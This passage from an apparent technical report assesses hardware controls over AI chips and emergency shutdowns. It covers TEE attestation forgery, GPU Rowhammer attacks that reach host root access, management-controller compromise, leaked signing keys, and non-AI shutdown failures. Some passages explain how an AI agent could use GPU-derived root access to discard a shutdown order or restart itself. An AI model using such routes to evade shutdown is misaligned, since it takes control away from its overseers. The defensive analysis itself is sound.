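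The answer fails when the control is meant to restrain the operator. Suppose a treaty lets a company keep its GPUs on condition that they run only approved models, and inspectors check this by remote attestation. The company employs the guards and can open its own servers whenever it likes. It may need to do so only once, because a single stolen key can sign reports for many machines until somebody notices. Cheating with many GPUs would then be hardly more difficult than cheating with a few.

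Forged attestation would also defeat the restart control in which a developer releases a model's decryption key only to machines that pass attestation. An owner who passes with a forged report can copy the decrypted model, then load that copy if the developer withholds the key after the next shutdown.

Sellers and users of TEEs often expect more from them than the makers promise. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the technology as separating who runs a chip from who secures it and who controls the data. BuilderNet, a service that assembles transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, uses Intel's TEE to provide that separation. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest BuilderNet operator could extract the service's secrets and trade ahead of its users undetected.

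Some attacks on attestation keys don't need physical access, so vendors can't dismiss them as out of scope. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server processor. One flaw let the researchers run their own code on the chip's security processor. Another let them read a secret seed in the chip's fuses, from which the chip derives its attestation keys. AMD can repair the flaws in software, but an update can't replace a seed that has already leaked.

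#### Proposed repairs

The most direct fix is encryption that gives a different result each time, even for the same data. Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers worked this way, but it protected at most 512 megabytes of memory. Intel moved to deterministic encryption on servers to protect up to a terabyte. Intel has indicated that no update can change the encryption engine in existing processors, and *TEE Anchor* calls it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

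Some TEE users have therefore started checking where their machines are. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to assure users that a protected virtual machine is running in a data centre. According to Chuang and colleagues, several blockchain projects are also building lists of individual processors in places they consider secure, so that only those processors can obtain the projects' secrets.

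Location checks would exclude a hobbyist with a server in a garage but do little to stop an owner whose data centre is on the approved list. Sealed server cases and inspections would be more useful against such an owner, because the attacker has to insert an interposer into a memory socket. Designs that need no secret on the chip, such as Petrie's embedded locks, avoid the problem more completely.

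### Bit flips in GPU memory

Rowhammer is an attack on memory that needs no physical access. A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, with the cells arranged in rows. Reading one row repeatedly makes charge leak in the rows beside it. The chip restores every cell's charge many times a second, but if enough leaks away first, the bit flips. A program can therefore change data it has no permission to access by reading its own data very quickly.

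In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed that repeatedly opening a row of memory on a discrete graphics card can flip bits in nearby rows. Researchers had known of this problem in ordinary computer memory for over a decade. The team tested Nvidia's RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. The most vulnerable cell flipped after about 12,300 openings of a nearby row between refreshes. They found only eight flips in the four sections of memory, or banks, that they tested.

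A single bit flip cut the accuracy of one model, ResNet50, from 80% to under 0.1%, about what random guessing would achieve with the test's 1,000 categories. The image-recognition models in the test stored each weight in 16 bits, five of which set the number's scale. Changing the highest of those five from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768 and overwhelms the others. Flips in less important bits had almost no effect.

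The attacker had to share the GPU with the victim, and the card's error correction had to be off. Placing the right weight on the weak cell also took some luck, but eight attempts were usually enough.

#### From the GPU to the host

A bit flip in a page table, which tells the GPU which parts of physical memory each program may use, does more damage than a flip in a model weight. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a flip to redirect one of a program's page table entries to another page table. The program could then rewrite its own permissions and use all of the GPU's memory. In their tests, it read other programs' cryptographic keys and a language model's weights. It also reduced an image model's accuracy to zero by altering a single instruction in an Nvidia software library.

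From there the program took over the host. The GPU's driver runs with the operating system's highest privileges and trusts some data from the GPU. False data made the driver write to the wrong places in the host's memory, which gave the attacker root access, or full control of the operating system. The attack worked even when the IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, was switched on.

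Two other teams had independently reached the host by a simpler route, with attacks called GDDRHammer and GeForge that require the IOMMU to be off. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that it is off by default. GDDRHammer alters the GPU's page tables, while GeForge alters the directory that points to them. heise online's *GPUBreach* reported that GDDRHammer doesn't give the attacker higher privileges on the host, but Andrew Kwong, one of GDDRHammer's inventors, said it gives access to all of the CPU's memory and completely compromises the machine.

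This access would let an attacker interfere with a shutdown. An order to stop an AI agent usually goes through the host's operating system, and a program with root access can discard the order or restart the agent afterwards. To gain root access, the attacker needs only permission to run code on the GPU. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, sandboxed AI agents and any software package that a training program downloads may already have that permission.

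### How an attack got past error correction

In 2025, Nvidia advised turning on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits with the data. On the cards in these tests, ECC can repair one wrong bit in each block of 16 bytes and detect two. It takes up about 6% of the memory and slows some work by up to 10%. Lin and colleagues found two cloud companies renting out vulnerable cards with ECC off by default.

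Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) overcame ECC with *GPUThor*, an attack that produces far more bit flips than earlier ones. GDDR6 memory has a built-in defence that tracks frequently opened rows and refreshes their neighbours. Earlier attacks evaded it by opening decoy rows, which took up most of their time. GPUThor also evades the defence, but opens the rows next to its target up to 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did. With ECC off, it took over the A6000's host in 1.1 minutes, compared with 21.9 hours for the older method.

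| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte on an A6000 | Works with ECC on? | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | No | Destroys a model's accuracy |
| GeForge | 18 | No | Control of the host if the IOMMU is off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | No | Control of the host even if the IOMMU is on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | No | Access to all host memory if the IOMMU is off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Yes | Control of the host; with ECC on, the IOMMU usually has to be off |

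With ECC on, GPUThor caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on the A6000. Each error stopped every program on the card until somebody reset it. If a cloud company took about 20 minutes to restore the machine each time, the card would be out of service for nearly a quarter of the day. After the ninth error in one bank, the card's diagnostics marked it as defective.

These errors can also give an attacker control of the host. The GPU keeps running programs for about 10 milliseconds after it detects an uncorrectable error, which is long enough for a program to use a corrupted page table if the IOMMU is off. In one case, three bits flipped together, and ECC treated them as a single-bit error and wrongly changed a fourth bit. The program kept running and gained control of the host even with the IOMMU on. Finding suitable memory cells took four days, and the final attack took less than two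 minutes.

Lin and colleagues could turn ECC on for only one of the four card models they tested, their own A6000, because the other three cards were in a cloud that didn't offer the option. The Next Web nevertheless reports that the takeover works with ECC on for all four.

Nvidia now recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, watching for unusual numbers of memory errors, and limiting who may share a GPU, according to a notice by OSG (2026), an American network for sharing research computers. Together, ECC and the IOMMU stop all the demonstrated takeovers except the one that used the triple flip. Triple flips may be more common than this one case suggests, because the researchers tested only four of the A6000's 384 banks with ECC on. If the other banks were similar, the card would have about a hundred such weak spots, although a single case is a very poor basis for an estimate.

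### Are data-centre GPUs affected?

Large AI models mostly run on GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside the processor inside the chip package. When Lin and colleagues published GPUBreach in 2026, nobody had demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on a GPU with HBM. Their GPUThor tests later that year did not produce one either.

| Memory | Cards tested | Bit flips |
|---|---|---|
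| GDDR6, older workstation and consumer cards | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000, RTX 3060 | Yes |
| GDDR6, other cards | RTX 3080 laptop, A10, L4, L40, Ada workstation cards | None |
| GDDR6X | RTX 4090 | None |
| HBM2 | A30 | None |
| HBM2e | A100 | None |

The GDDRHammer and GeForge teams tested more cards. Tom's Hardware's *New 'GeForge' and 'GDDRHammer' attacks can fully infiltrate your system* says they tested 25 cards with GDDR6 and found most vulnerable. They couldn't produce the effect on newer cards with GDDR6X or GDDR7.

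HBM is also vulnerable to Rowhammer in principle. When other researchers tested HBM2 chips on special equipment, bits began to flip after a row was opened about 20,000 times, compared with 12,300 on the A6000. GPUs with HBM may have better defences against hammering, or their error correction may hide single flips. Nvidia's security notice says Rowhammer may affect Hopper and Blackwell, the company's two latest data-centre generations in these studies.

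The Next Web raised the possibility that GPUThor's takeover works on the A100, which companies used to train many earlier models. Lin and colleagues said only that the A100's error correction is of the same basic kind as the A6000's, so three bit flips in one block would also get past it. An attacker would first have to cause those flips, and nobody has shown how to cause even one on an A100.

### Remote power control

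If a GPU program has taken over the host, operators could cut the server's power through its baseboard management controller as a backup, but both Nvidia's researchers and real attackers have broken into such controllers.

An intruder who took over a server's management controller could falsely report that the server was off, or turn it back on after a real shutdown. A flaw shared by thousands of servers could also let an intruder turn them all off at once.

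The controller also has its own connection to the GPU. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* explains that administrators can check through this connection whether ECC is on and refers them to Nvidia's instructions for changing the setting. An intruder with the same access might be able to turn ECC off and make the GPU easier to attack.

On many servers, software with root access can send commands to the management controller over an internal connection without knowing its password. A program that used GPUBreach to gain root access might therefore disable both the ordinary shutdown and the backup. Lin and colleagues stopped once they controlled the host, so the step from host to controller is an inference from how servers work. Where the server allows it, operators can reduce the risk by blocking commands from the host to the controller.

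Staff can test the controller by ordering a power-off and checking the electricity meter, but an intruder could let the test succeed and then block the power-off in a real emergency. Operators therefore need a manual switch as a last resort.

### What the experiments leave unknown

The cost of a laboratory attack can matter as much as its success. TEE.fail showed that equipment costing less than a laptop can read a server's memory bus, so people who rely on server TEEs can no longer argue that this requires a specialist laboratory.

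The experiments give almost no information about how often such attacks happen. A data-centre owner who copied a key from its own server would have no reason to report it, and a passive interposer may leave no trace in the server's logs. Rowhammer can cause a burst of memory errors, which makes it easier to notice, but only if somebody monitors the error counts. GPUThor's counts became unreliable after a few thousand corrected errors.

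The results also do not show how many GPUs in a large data centre would be vulnerable. Lin and colleagues tested four banks on each card, and the A5000 produced about five times as many bit flips per gigabyte as the A4000. Memory chips of the same type can differ too. An attack that takes a minute on one card could take days on another, or fail.

Failed attacks are weaker evidence than successful ones. In 2025, Lin and colleagues wrote that ECC could effectively mitigate GPUHammer at a reasonable cost, but the next year members of the same team defeated ECC. The attack patterns tried so far caused no bit flips on the A100 and A30 cards tested. That gives operators of data-centre GPUs some reassurance, but it falls well short of proving that HBM is safe.

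## Case records of stolen and leaked signing keys

In the best-documented losses of signing keys outside the laboratory, most of the keys were in ordinary files that intruders stole or employees published. Nobody is known to have opened a server or flipped a bit in its memory in these cases. Microsoft disabled one stolen key nine days after the first sign of an intrusion, but some PCs will accept another company's leaked keys for as long as the hardware works.

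### Nvidia's code-signing keys

In February 2022, the group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network. According to ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* (2022), the data it leaked included two code-signing certificates and their private keys. Nvidia had used the keys to sign Windows software such as drivers, which run with the operating system's highest privileges. Windows normally refuses to load an unsigned driver, so the leak let anyone pass off a malicious driver as Nvidia's. Nvidia signs its GPU firmware with a separate key.

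The Lapsus$ thieves had no known connection to a government. *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major cyber incidents, describes Lapsus$ as a loose group with eight to ten known members, some of them juveniles. Lapsus$ and similar groups bought stolen passwords, tricked employees and hijacked phone numbers to intercept login codes.

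The group wanted publicity, so the loss became public within days. TechTarget's *Hackers using stolen Nvidia certificates to sign malware* reported that Nvidia learned of the intrusion on 23 February. The group gave the company until 4 March to make some of its code open source, according to ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022). By then, researchers were finding malware with Nvidia signatures, including a version of Quasar, a program for controlling other people's computers.

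The two leaked Nvidia certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, according to TechPowerUp. Windows still accepted them because it makes an exception for drivers signed with certificates issued before 29 July 2015, so that old hardware keeps working. Microsoft could revoke the certificates, but Tyson warned in *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* that this might also block older, genuine Nvidia drivers.

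Criminals kept using the leak for months. *#StopRansomware* (2022), a joint advisory by CISA and the FBI, describes how the gang behind the Cuba ransomware disabled victims' security software with a driver signed using a leaked Nvidia certificate. *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* (2022), by the security company Sophos, lists an Nvidia-signed version that someone uploaded to a public malware database on 20 September, almost seven months after the theft. Microsoft revokes a certificate only after someone reports its misuse, and each PC then needs a security update before it will block the driver.

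Sophos found ten related drivers with other companies' signatures. Seven had genuine signatures from Microsoft's approval programme. Sophos couldn't say how the gang had obtained them, but it describes malicious drivers that passed Microsoft's approval, not a stolen Microsoft key.

### The Microsoft key used by Storm-0558

Storm-0558 is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that investigators link to the Chinese government. In May and June 2023, it read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

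The group had one of Microsoft's signing keys. When someone logs in to an email account, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a signed message that lets the person read their mail without entering a password each time. The key let the group sign its own tokens and get into accounts without logging in. It should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a second flaw made it work for business and government accounts too. Microsoft had started publishing its consumer and enterprise keys in one shared list without properly updating the software that had to tell them apart. As a result, the group could get into almost any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

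Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced consumer keys by hand but stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major cloud outage. The company had no automatic alert to warn staff about aging active keys, so the 2016 key still worked in 2023.

Microsoft does not know how the key got out. It investigated 46 hypotheses, including that an insider stole the key and that a quantum computer broke the encryption. In September 2023, it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. It soon realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but it did not correct the announcement until March 2024. The group had broken into Microsoft's corporate network through an engineer's account in 2021 and may have obtained the key then, although Microsoft has no direct evidence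 linking the two. If it did, the theft went unnoticed for about two years.

Security staff at the State Department, which raised the alarm, noticed unusual access to its mail systems on 15 June 2023. The next day, a rule they had written set off several alerts, using a detailed log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. The intruders had been reading email for at least a month. Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, and by 27 June it had cleared stored data across its systems so that existing forged tokens would stop working. Almost immediately, the intruders began sending phishing messages to get back in. They also kept trying to use the invalidated key, which helped Microsoft trace them because any new signature from it had to be a forgery.

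### Intel Boot Guard keys leaked through MSI

Intel's Boot Guard checks a PC's firmware before running it. The manufacturer permanently stores a digest of its main public key, a short fingerprint that identifies the key, in the chipset's fuses. The matching private key signs a file identifying a second key, and the second key signs another file containing the digest of the first piece of firmware. The PC checks each link in this chain in turn at start-up. Someone with both private keys can sign altered firmware that passes every check, but they still have to install it on the machine.

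In April 2023, a ransomware gang called Money Message stole 1.5 terabytes of data from the Taiwanese computer maker MSI. The gang published the data after failing to get a ransom, according to Help Net Security's *MSI's firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked* (2023). *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (2025), by Matrosov and Pagani of the firmware security company Binarly, reports that the archive contained four Boot Guard private keys covering 116 MSI devices. The archive also contained 27 keys for signing firmware updates and an Intel key that affected 14 devices from several manufacturers.

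Binarly identified the keys by early May, within weeks of the theft. Its post *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) reports that the company searched MSI's published firmware and found no malicious code inserted during the breach. The post also warns that revoking such keys could take years or be impossible by design. It lists 166 products affected by the Boot Guard keys, while the later report and the first news coverage both give 116.

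Intel's signing tools may have contributed to the loss. Binarly's *Dissecting Intel's Explanation of Key Usage in Integrated Firmware Images (IFWI)* points out that most of them are designed to read the private key from an ordinary file. A manufacturer that wanted to keep its key in an HSM would have had to adapt the tools.

In October 2022, before the MSI leak, someone posted five other Boot Guard private keys on GitHub, along with firmware source code for Lenovo computers. Those keys affected 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel. Binarly discovered that Intel and Supermicro devices were using the same key, so one leak compromised the products of companies that had not caused it.

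### The test key in finished products

The losses known as PKfail began with a platform key that nobody was supposed to use. The platform key is the master key for Secure Boot, the industry's standard version of the start-up check on PCs. Whoever holds its private half can change the lists of software that a PC will start or block.

American Megatrends International (AMI), which supplies firmware to many PC makers, included a test platform key in its sample code. It expected each maker to replace it with its own key, and labelled the certificate "DO NOT TRUST". Many makers shipped the test key anyway. Someone then published the key's private half on GitHub in an encrypted file with a four-character password, which any password-cracking program could guess. Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) attributes the leak to a suspected employee of a company that designs devices for other brands.

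The private key was on GitHub for a year or more before Binarly noticed it in early 2024. TechSpot dates the leak to late 2022 and reports that more than 200 models used the key, while Matrosov and Pagani place the leak in 2023. Devices had shipped with untrusted platform keys since long before the leak. Binarly found 22 such keys in firmware released between May 2012 and June 2024, on almost 900 devices. More than 10% of the firmware images in its collection contained one. Only one private key is known to have been published, but suppliers had shared the test keys with their business partners, so nobody knows how many copies exist.

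PC makers could fix the problem because a platform key is stored in rewritable memory. Owners could install new firmware. Alternatively, they could follow the advice of CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, and use a tool from Microsoft and its partners to replace the key. Matrosov and Pagani found no affected devices among those released in the first months of 2025.

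Even careful companies could leave a test key in their firmware. Dell had written software that replaced AMI's test key on some of its product lines, but the firmware for one of its desktop PCs still contained the key.

### Cases from 2025

In early 2025, an outside tip led Binarly to two more Boot Guard private keys in a firmware update for laptops made by Clevo. The update was publicly available for download, and some of its files contained the keys unencrypted. Matrosov and Pagani found 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices that relied on these keys.

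Google's security team found a flaw in how AMD processors verify new microcode, the low-level instructions that control how a processor carries out its work. The chips check a signature before accepting an update, but the check relied on an example key that NIST had published to illustrate the method. With this key, the team could forge updates that the chips accepted, although an attacker would first need high-level access to the machine. The key was already public, so nobody had to steal it and secure storage would not have helped. AMD issued new microcode to fix the problem.

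Another test key affects the baseboard management controllers that operators use to switch off servers remotely. Binarly found that on some Supermicro servers, the controller's start-up code was signed with a key labelled "DO NOT TRUST". Supermicro replied that the key had not leaked and that it guards the key as closely as its production keys. Matrosov and Pagani accept that the key hasn't leaked but doubt that it is as well protected, since only the production certificates appear to come from a hardware security module. They suspect that the public half is stored in write-once memory. If they are right and the private half ever leaked, an intruder could install firmware that falsely reported a server as switched off, and Supermicro might be unable to revoke the key.

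### Which custody measures would have helped

None of the custody measures proposed for AI chips would have prevented all four of the main losses:

| Lost key | HSM | Quorum signing | Separate keys per batch | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's code-signing keys | Yes, because intruders couldn't have copied them | Yes, if the holders had separate networks | Hardly, because Windows would accept each key for any driver | No, because Windows accepted expired certificates |
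| Microsoft's login key | Probably, but the cause is unknown | Perhaps between machines; people couldn't approve every login | Yes, by exposing fewer customers | Yes, because the key would not have worked in 2023 |
| MSI's Boot Guard keys | Yes, with different signing tools | Yes, if the holders had separate networks | Partly; four keys already divided the risk | No, because the fuses are permanent |
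| AMI's test platform key | Only if each PC maker had created its own key | No, because AMI shared the key deliberately | Yes, by limiting each leak to a few products | Yes, through firmware updates |

HSMs would have been the most useful measure overall, because they prevent intruders from copying a key out of a file. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends them or similar isolated storage, but acknowledges that ordinary HSMs may not be able to handle the volume of signatures the largest services need. Petrie's embedded locks could have the same problem, since they might need 23,000 signatures a second. An HSM also does not check whether its owner should sign something, so Microsoft's signatures on the malicious drivers would have been valid however securely it stored the key.

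Rotating keys limits the damage from an unnoticed theft. The Board suggests replacing keys automatically, perhaps every month. A key stolen in 2021 would then have been useless long before May 2023. But Microsoft's reason for stopping rotation is a warning for anyone designing chip licences. If a faulty key change could stop every licensed chip at once, the people responsible would be strongly tempted to postpone it. They would need to test the change on a few chips first and keep the old key valid until the new one worked.

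Separate keys limit the damage from a theft but are harder to look after. Matrosov and Pagani counted six platform keys across all of Acer's firmware and 154 across Lenovo's. If one of Acer's keys leaked, the company might have to update a large share of its products. A leaked Lenovo key would affect fewer products, but Lenovo has many more keys to protect.

Test keys need a different safeguard. The makers of a licence-checking chip would use a test authorisation key during development, and dozens of engineers might have copies. If the factory built the matching public key into the finished chips by mistake, any of those engineers could license the chips indefinitely. Someone independent should therefore check that the first production chips contain the intended public key before the factory makes any more.

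The Board also recommends detecting forgeries after a key theft by recording login tokens when they are issued and rejecting any that aren't on record, as Google does for many of its tokens. An offline chip couldn't consult such a record, but inspectors could compare the number of licences the chip had used with the number its authoriser had issued. This would work only if the chip kept a count that its owner couldn't alter.

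### Replacing a key after a theft

The owner of a signing key can revoke it only by changing every device that accepts its signatures. Microsoft could do this quickly because it ran the servers that checked the tokens. Nvidia's certificates were harder to revoke because hundreds of millions of Windows PCs might accept them, and each one needed an update. Fixing PKfail required new firmware or a special tool, which many owners of older PCs will never install.

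Secure Boot blocks programs on a list of revoked software. Microsoft and the UEFI Forum, the industry body behind the standard, both distribute this list, but Matrosov and Pagani found that the Forum's version lacked some entries in Microsoft's. PC makers that used the Forum's version left their products open to a publicly known attack for more than six months.

A key fixed in silicon is even harder to replace. The chip stores the key's digest in fuses. Each fuse starts as a 0, and the factory can permanently change it to a 1. A new key's digest would almost certainly require some of the 1s to become 0s again, so the chip continues to accept the old key. This is why firmware released in 2025 still relied on Boot Guard keys that had leaked in 2022 and 2023.

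A manufacturer can prepare for a leaked signing key by storing the digests of several keys on the chip, each with a fuse that disables the key when blown. If the first key leaks, an update blows its fuse and the chip switches to the second. But the manufacturer has to choose all the keys before selling the chip and store their private halves separately.

Rewritable memory makes a leaked key easier to replace, but the replacement process needs protection because an attacker could otherwise use it to install their own key.

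Chip licences add a problem that none of these cases had. Most owners of vulnerable PCs had good reason to install the repair, but the owner of an unlicensed AI chip would benefit from a stolen authorisation key and would refuse any update that revoked it. Denying new licences to chips with old firmware wouldn't help, because the owner could sign licences with the stolen key. The remaining options would be to cut the power, seize the chips or wait for them to wear out.

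### Losses missing from the record

These cases became public because someone published the keys or a victim noticed their misuse. A criminal gang seeking a ransom has a reason to announce a theft, but a spy or a company running unlicensed chips would want to keep it secret. The State Department caught Storm-0558 partly because it had paid for a log that few other victims had, and Microsoft still lacked the records to trace the original theft. The Board recommends that cloud companies keep logs of access to a signing key for at least two years after the key expires.

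These cases don't show how often signing keys are stolen, because nobody publishes how many have remained safe. Binarly's percentages describe the firmware images in its own collection, not the PCs in use, and the company sells software that looks for these faults. Its findings are specific enough for others to check, but it had no reason to collect examples of keys that manufacturers had protected well.

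None of these keys controlled the shutdown of an AI system. The Microsoft key is the closest parallel, because one signature could grant access across a worldwide service. However, Microsoft could cancel the key without anyone else's cooperation. An authorisation key for AI chips might be better protected than any of these, since its custodians would know from the start that governments wanted to steal it. But it would have to stay secret for as long as the chips were in use.

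## Accident records of emergency shutdown systems outside AI

Chemical plants, rockets and data centres have needed emergency shutdowns during fires, flight failures and at least one cyberattack. Investigators and journalists have published accounts of several of these emergencies, which provide a check on the engineering analysis of independent backups. In the three best-documented cases, one part of the shutdown system worked as designed while another failed or was missing.

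### Malware in a plant's safety system

In 2017, hackers installed malware called Triton on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers, Schneider Electric's Triconex model, shut the plant down safely in an emergency and are the kind of backup that IEC's standards describe.

Disabling an emergency shutdown system causes no visible trouble until pressure or temperature exceeds safe limits and nothing stops the process. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the Triton malware came from a Russian government research institute and gave the attackers complete remote control of the safety system.

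A key switch physically protected the controllers. Engineers turn it to "program" to change a controller's instructions and should turn it back afterwards. According to a US government advisory reproduced by GCVE, a vulnerability database, the Triton malware needed access to the safety network and a switch in the program position. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* reported that the plant's switch was in program mode during the attack. The plant had also connected its safety system to its operations network, against standard practice. Turning the key back would have kept the malware out, and isolating the safety network would have made a remote attack much harder.

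The detail about the key comes from a security company, and the FBI's notice doesn't mention the switch's position. The FBI recommends that companies audit their physical keys, isolate their safety networks and show operators an alarm whenever a switch is in program mode. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also advises staff to remove and secure the key.

Bugs in the Triton malware caused an anomaly that several of the safety controllers detected, and the plant automatically went into its safe state. Dark Reading (2018) reported that two safety systems tripped. The controllers could stop the process without recognising an attack, because a fail-safe design should shut the process down when the controllers' own operation goes wrong. Investigators then found the malware while examining the shutdown. The FBI dates its use at the plant to June and August 2017, so the first use apparently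 went unnoticed. If the staff had treated the August shutdown as a nuisance and restarted the plant, the malware might have stayed in place.

A data centre with a backup switch for cutting power could repeat the plant's mistake. Electricians servicing the switch might close a bypass to keep the servers running, then forget to open it afterwards. The panel would look normal, but its button would no longer stop the servers. An alarm should sound for as long as the bypass is closed. After any unexplained stop, staff should find the cause before they restore power.

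This case is reassuring only about careless attackers, because a version of Triton without the bugs might not have tripped the controllers. According to the FBI, the attackers later got into a file server again to collect information on how the plant had responded. The plant itself did nothing to stay on, but an AI agent could be both the process that needs stopping and the attacker studying the shutdown, and it might have easier access to the incident reports than an outsider would.

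### Why rockets carry a separate destruct system

A rocket that veers off course can hit a town, so large rockets carry a flight termination system to destroy them before they do. The system usually consists of explosive charges that tear open the propellant tanks and equipment that detonates the charges on command.

Guidance failures are a common reason for needing a destruct system. Jonathan O'Callaghan describes in *Aerospace America* how an exposed wire short-circuited the guidance computer of a Titan IV about 40 seconds after launch in 1998. Controllers destroyed the rocket five seconds later. In 2011, a Minuteman missile headed east over California instead of west over the Pacific, and a former Air Force commander recalled that two parts of its guidance gave conflicting readings of its direction. A destruct system that relied on the same guidance might have failed in both cases. An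 older American launch rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), required an independent tracking source to confirm guidance data before anyone used it to decide whether to terminate a flight.

The Range Commanders Council, which sets common standards for American test ranges, updated its requirements for flight termination systems in June 2025. No single failure may disable the system, and nobody can reverse termination once it begins. Each of the system's two redundant halves needs its own power source, cables and connectors. Designers should place the halves as far apart as they can, for example on opposite sides of the rocket, and use as few components as possible.

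Range safety staff, who are separate from the rocket's owner, operate the destruct console, and the owner may not activate the system without their approval. An AI company could copy this by giving control of the backup shutdown to a team that doesn't report to the managers responsible for keeping the service running.

For remotely piloted aircraft with an autopilot, the standard requires an independent termination path that takes priority over the ordinary control link and that the link cannot override. Some aircraft without an autopilot instead use a dead man's switch, which makes them fall within a cleared area if they lose the control signal. This is safe only because the area is already clear, much as a hospital needs a fallback ready before its AI system stops.

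### Authenticating a destruct command

A false destruct command can destroy a rocket or aircraft worth millions of dollars. Many older American flight termination systems used a simple sequence of three unencrypted radio tones. *The Design and Development of the Prototype Enhanced Flight Termination System* attributes the loss of millions of dollars' worth of equipment to problems with such systems.

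*Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS) Flight Demonstration and Results* (Tow and Arce, 2008) reports that two wrongful terminations helped prompt a replacement flight termination system. One destroyed a Global Hawk, an uncrewed aircraft, in March 1999. The other ended a flight of the Strategic Target System, a target rocket, in November 2001.

In the replacement, each command is a digital message that identifies the test range, the transmitter and the vehicle, so a receiver can ignore commands meant for another vehicle. The message also contains a counter tied to the transmitter, which helps prevent forgery and replay. A counter suits a one-way radio link better than a nonce, because a nonce would require the vehicle to send a fresh number first.

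The message is encrypted with Triple DES, which requires the sender and receiver to hold the same secret key. A thief who copied the key from a receiver could therefore forge commands to any vehicle that used that key. Encryption also adds a way for a genuine command to fail, because a receiver loaded with the wrong key would ignore it. Separate error correction protects the message against radio interference.

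Tow and Arce reported that range staff successfully tested the new system on 16 October 2007 by destroying an air-to-air missile in flight. They also reported that staff had to keep the equipment in locked cabinets or controlled rooms, and that NASA headquarters had to approve the plans before its centres could test a receiver. Security rules that prevent wrongful shutdowns can therefore discourage the tests that would reveal a faulty shutdown system. A hand-operated power switch in a locked room avoids this problem because it needs no cryptographic key, although anyone who gets into the room can use it.

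### Starship's delayed break-up

When a flight needs a highly reliable safety system, US launch regulations (eCFR) require the equipment on the rocket to have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. Any equipment on the ground must separately meet the same target. If the onboard and ground equipment each failed once in 1,000 uses, and stopping the flight required both, the whole system would fail about once in 500 uses.

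Testing alone could hardly establish such a figure. A system that failed once in 1,000 uses would have a 5% chance of passing 2,995 tests in a row, because 0.999 multiplied by itself that many times is about 0.05. An operator would therefore need almost 3,000 consecutive successes to be 95% confident of meeting the target. No operator can destroy that many rockets in tests, so the Range Commanders Council accepts a system as reliable enough if its design follows the standard, its components pass extensive tests and the whole system passes checks before flight.

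Such methods can miss problems, as SpaceX's Starship showed. On 20 April 2023, the largest rocket ever launched lost control a few minutes after lifting off from Texas. Its onboard safety system automatically issued a destruct command, and SpaceX said that all the detonators fired as expected, but the rocket kept tumbling in one piece. O’Callaghan puts the delay before it broke up at 40 seconds, while Elon Musk put it at nearly a minute (Fortune, 2023).

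The charges apparently weren't powerful enough for such a large rocket. Musk said they "took way too long to rupture the tanks" and that the system needed a much longer detonating cord. He also thought the thicker air lower down had helped break the rocket apart. The pieces fell into the Gulf of Mexico. If the same failure had happened just after lift-off, the rocket might have reached spectators.

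SpaceX had automated the decision partly to save time, since a human operator typically takes three to five seconds to decide on termination and a computer takes milliseconds. An onboard computer can also act when the rocket is beyond the range of ground antennas. But these improvements affected only the decision, and the charges then took at least eight times as long to work as a human operator would have taken to decide.

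A second detonator or radio receiver wouldn't have fixed this, because it would have set off the same inadequate charges. The charges were a common cause, as described in the earlier arithmetic on shared failures. With special approval, the Range Commanders Council's standard allows both halves of a system to share one explosive charge if separate igniters can set it off from each end. This protects against a failed igniter but not against a charge that is too small.

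The regulator, the FAA (2023), required SpaceX to investigate under its supervision. In September, nearly five months after the flight, the agency accepted a report with 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the safety system. SpaceX's licence had covered only one launch, so to fly again the company had to apply for a change to the licence and show that it had made the corrections that affected public safety.

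SpaceX said it had improved the destruct system's reliability, according to SpaceNews. Zafar's *SpaceX Spills The Beans On Starship Flight 7’s Surprising Mid-Air Explosion* recounts that a later Starship broke up in January 2025 after a leak and a fire, and that the company reported all the safety systems had worked as expected. This is encouraging, but it is one case, and the company was judging its own equipment.

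Data-centre operators can test their shutdown mechanism much more easily than a rocket company can. They can move the work elsewhere, open the power switch and close it again. A company that tested each of 250 identical switches every month would complete 3,000 tests a year. The tests should be run under full electrical load, since a switch that opens easily when the servers are idle might jam or burn when they are busy.

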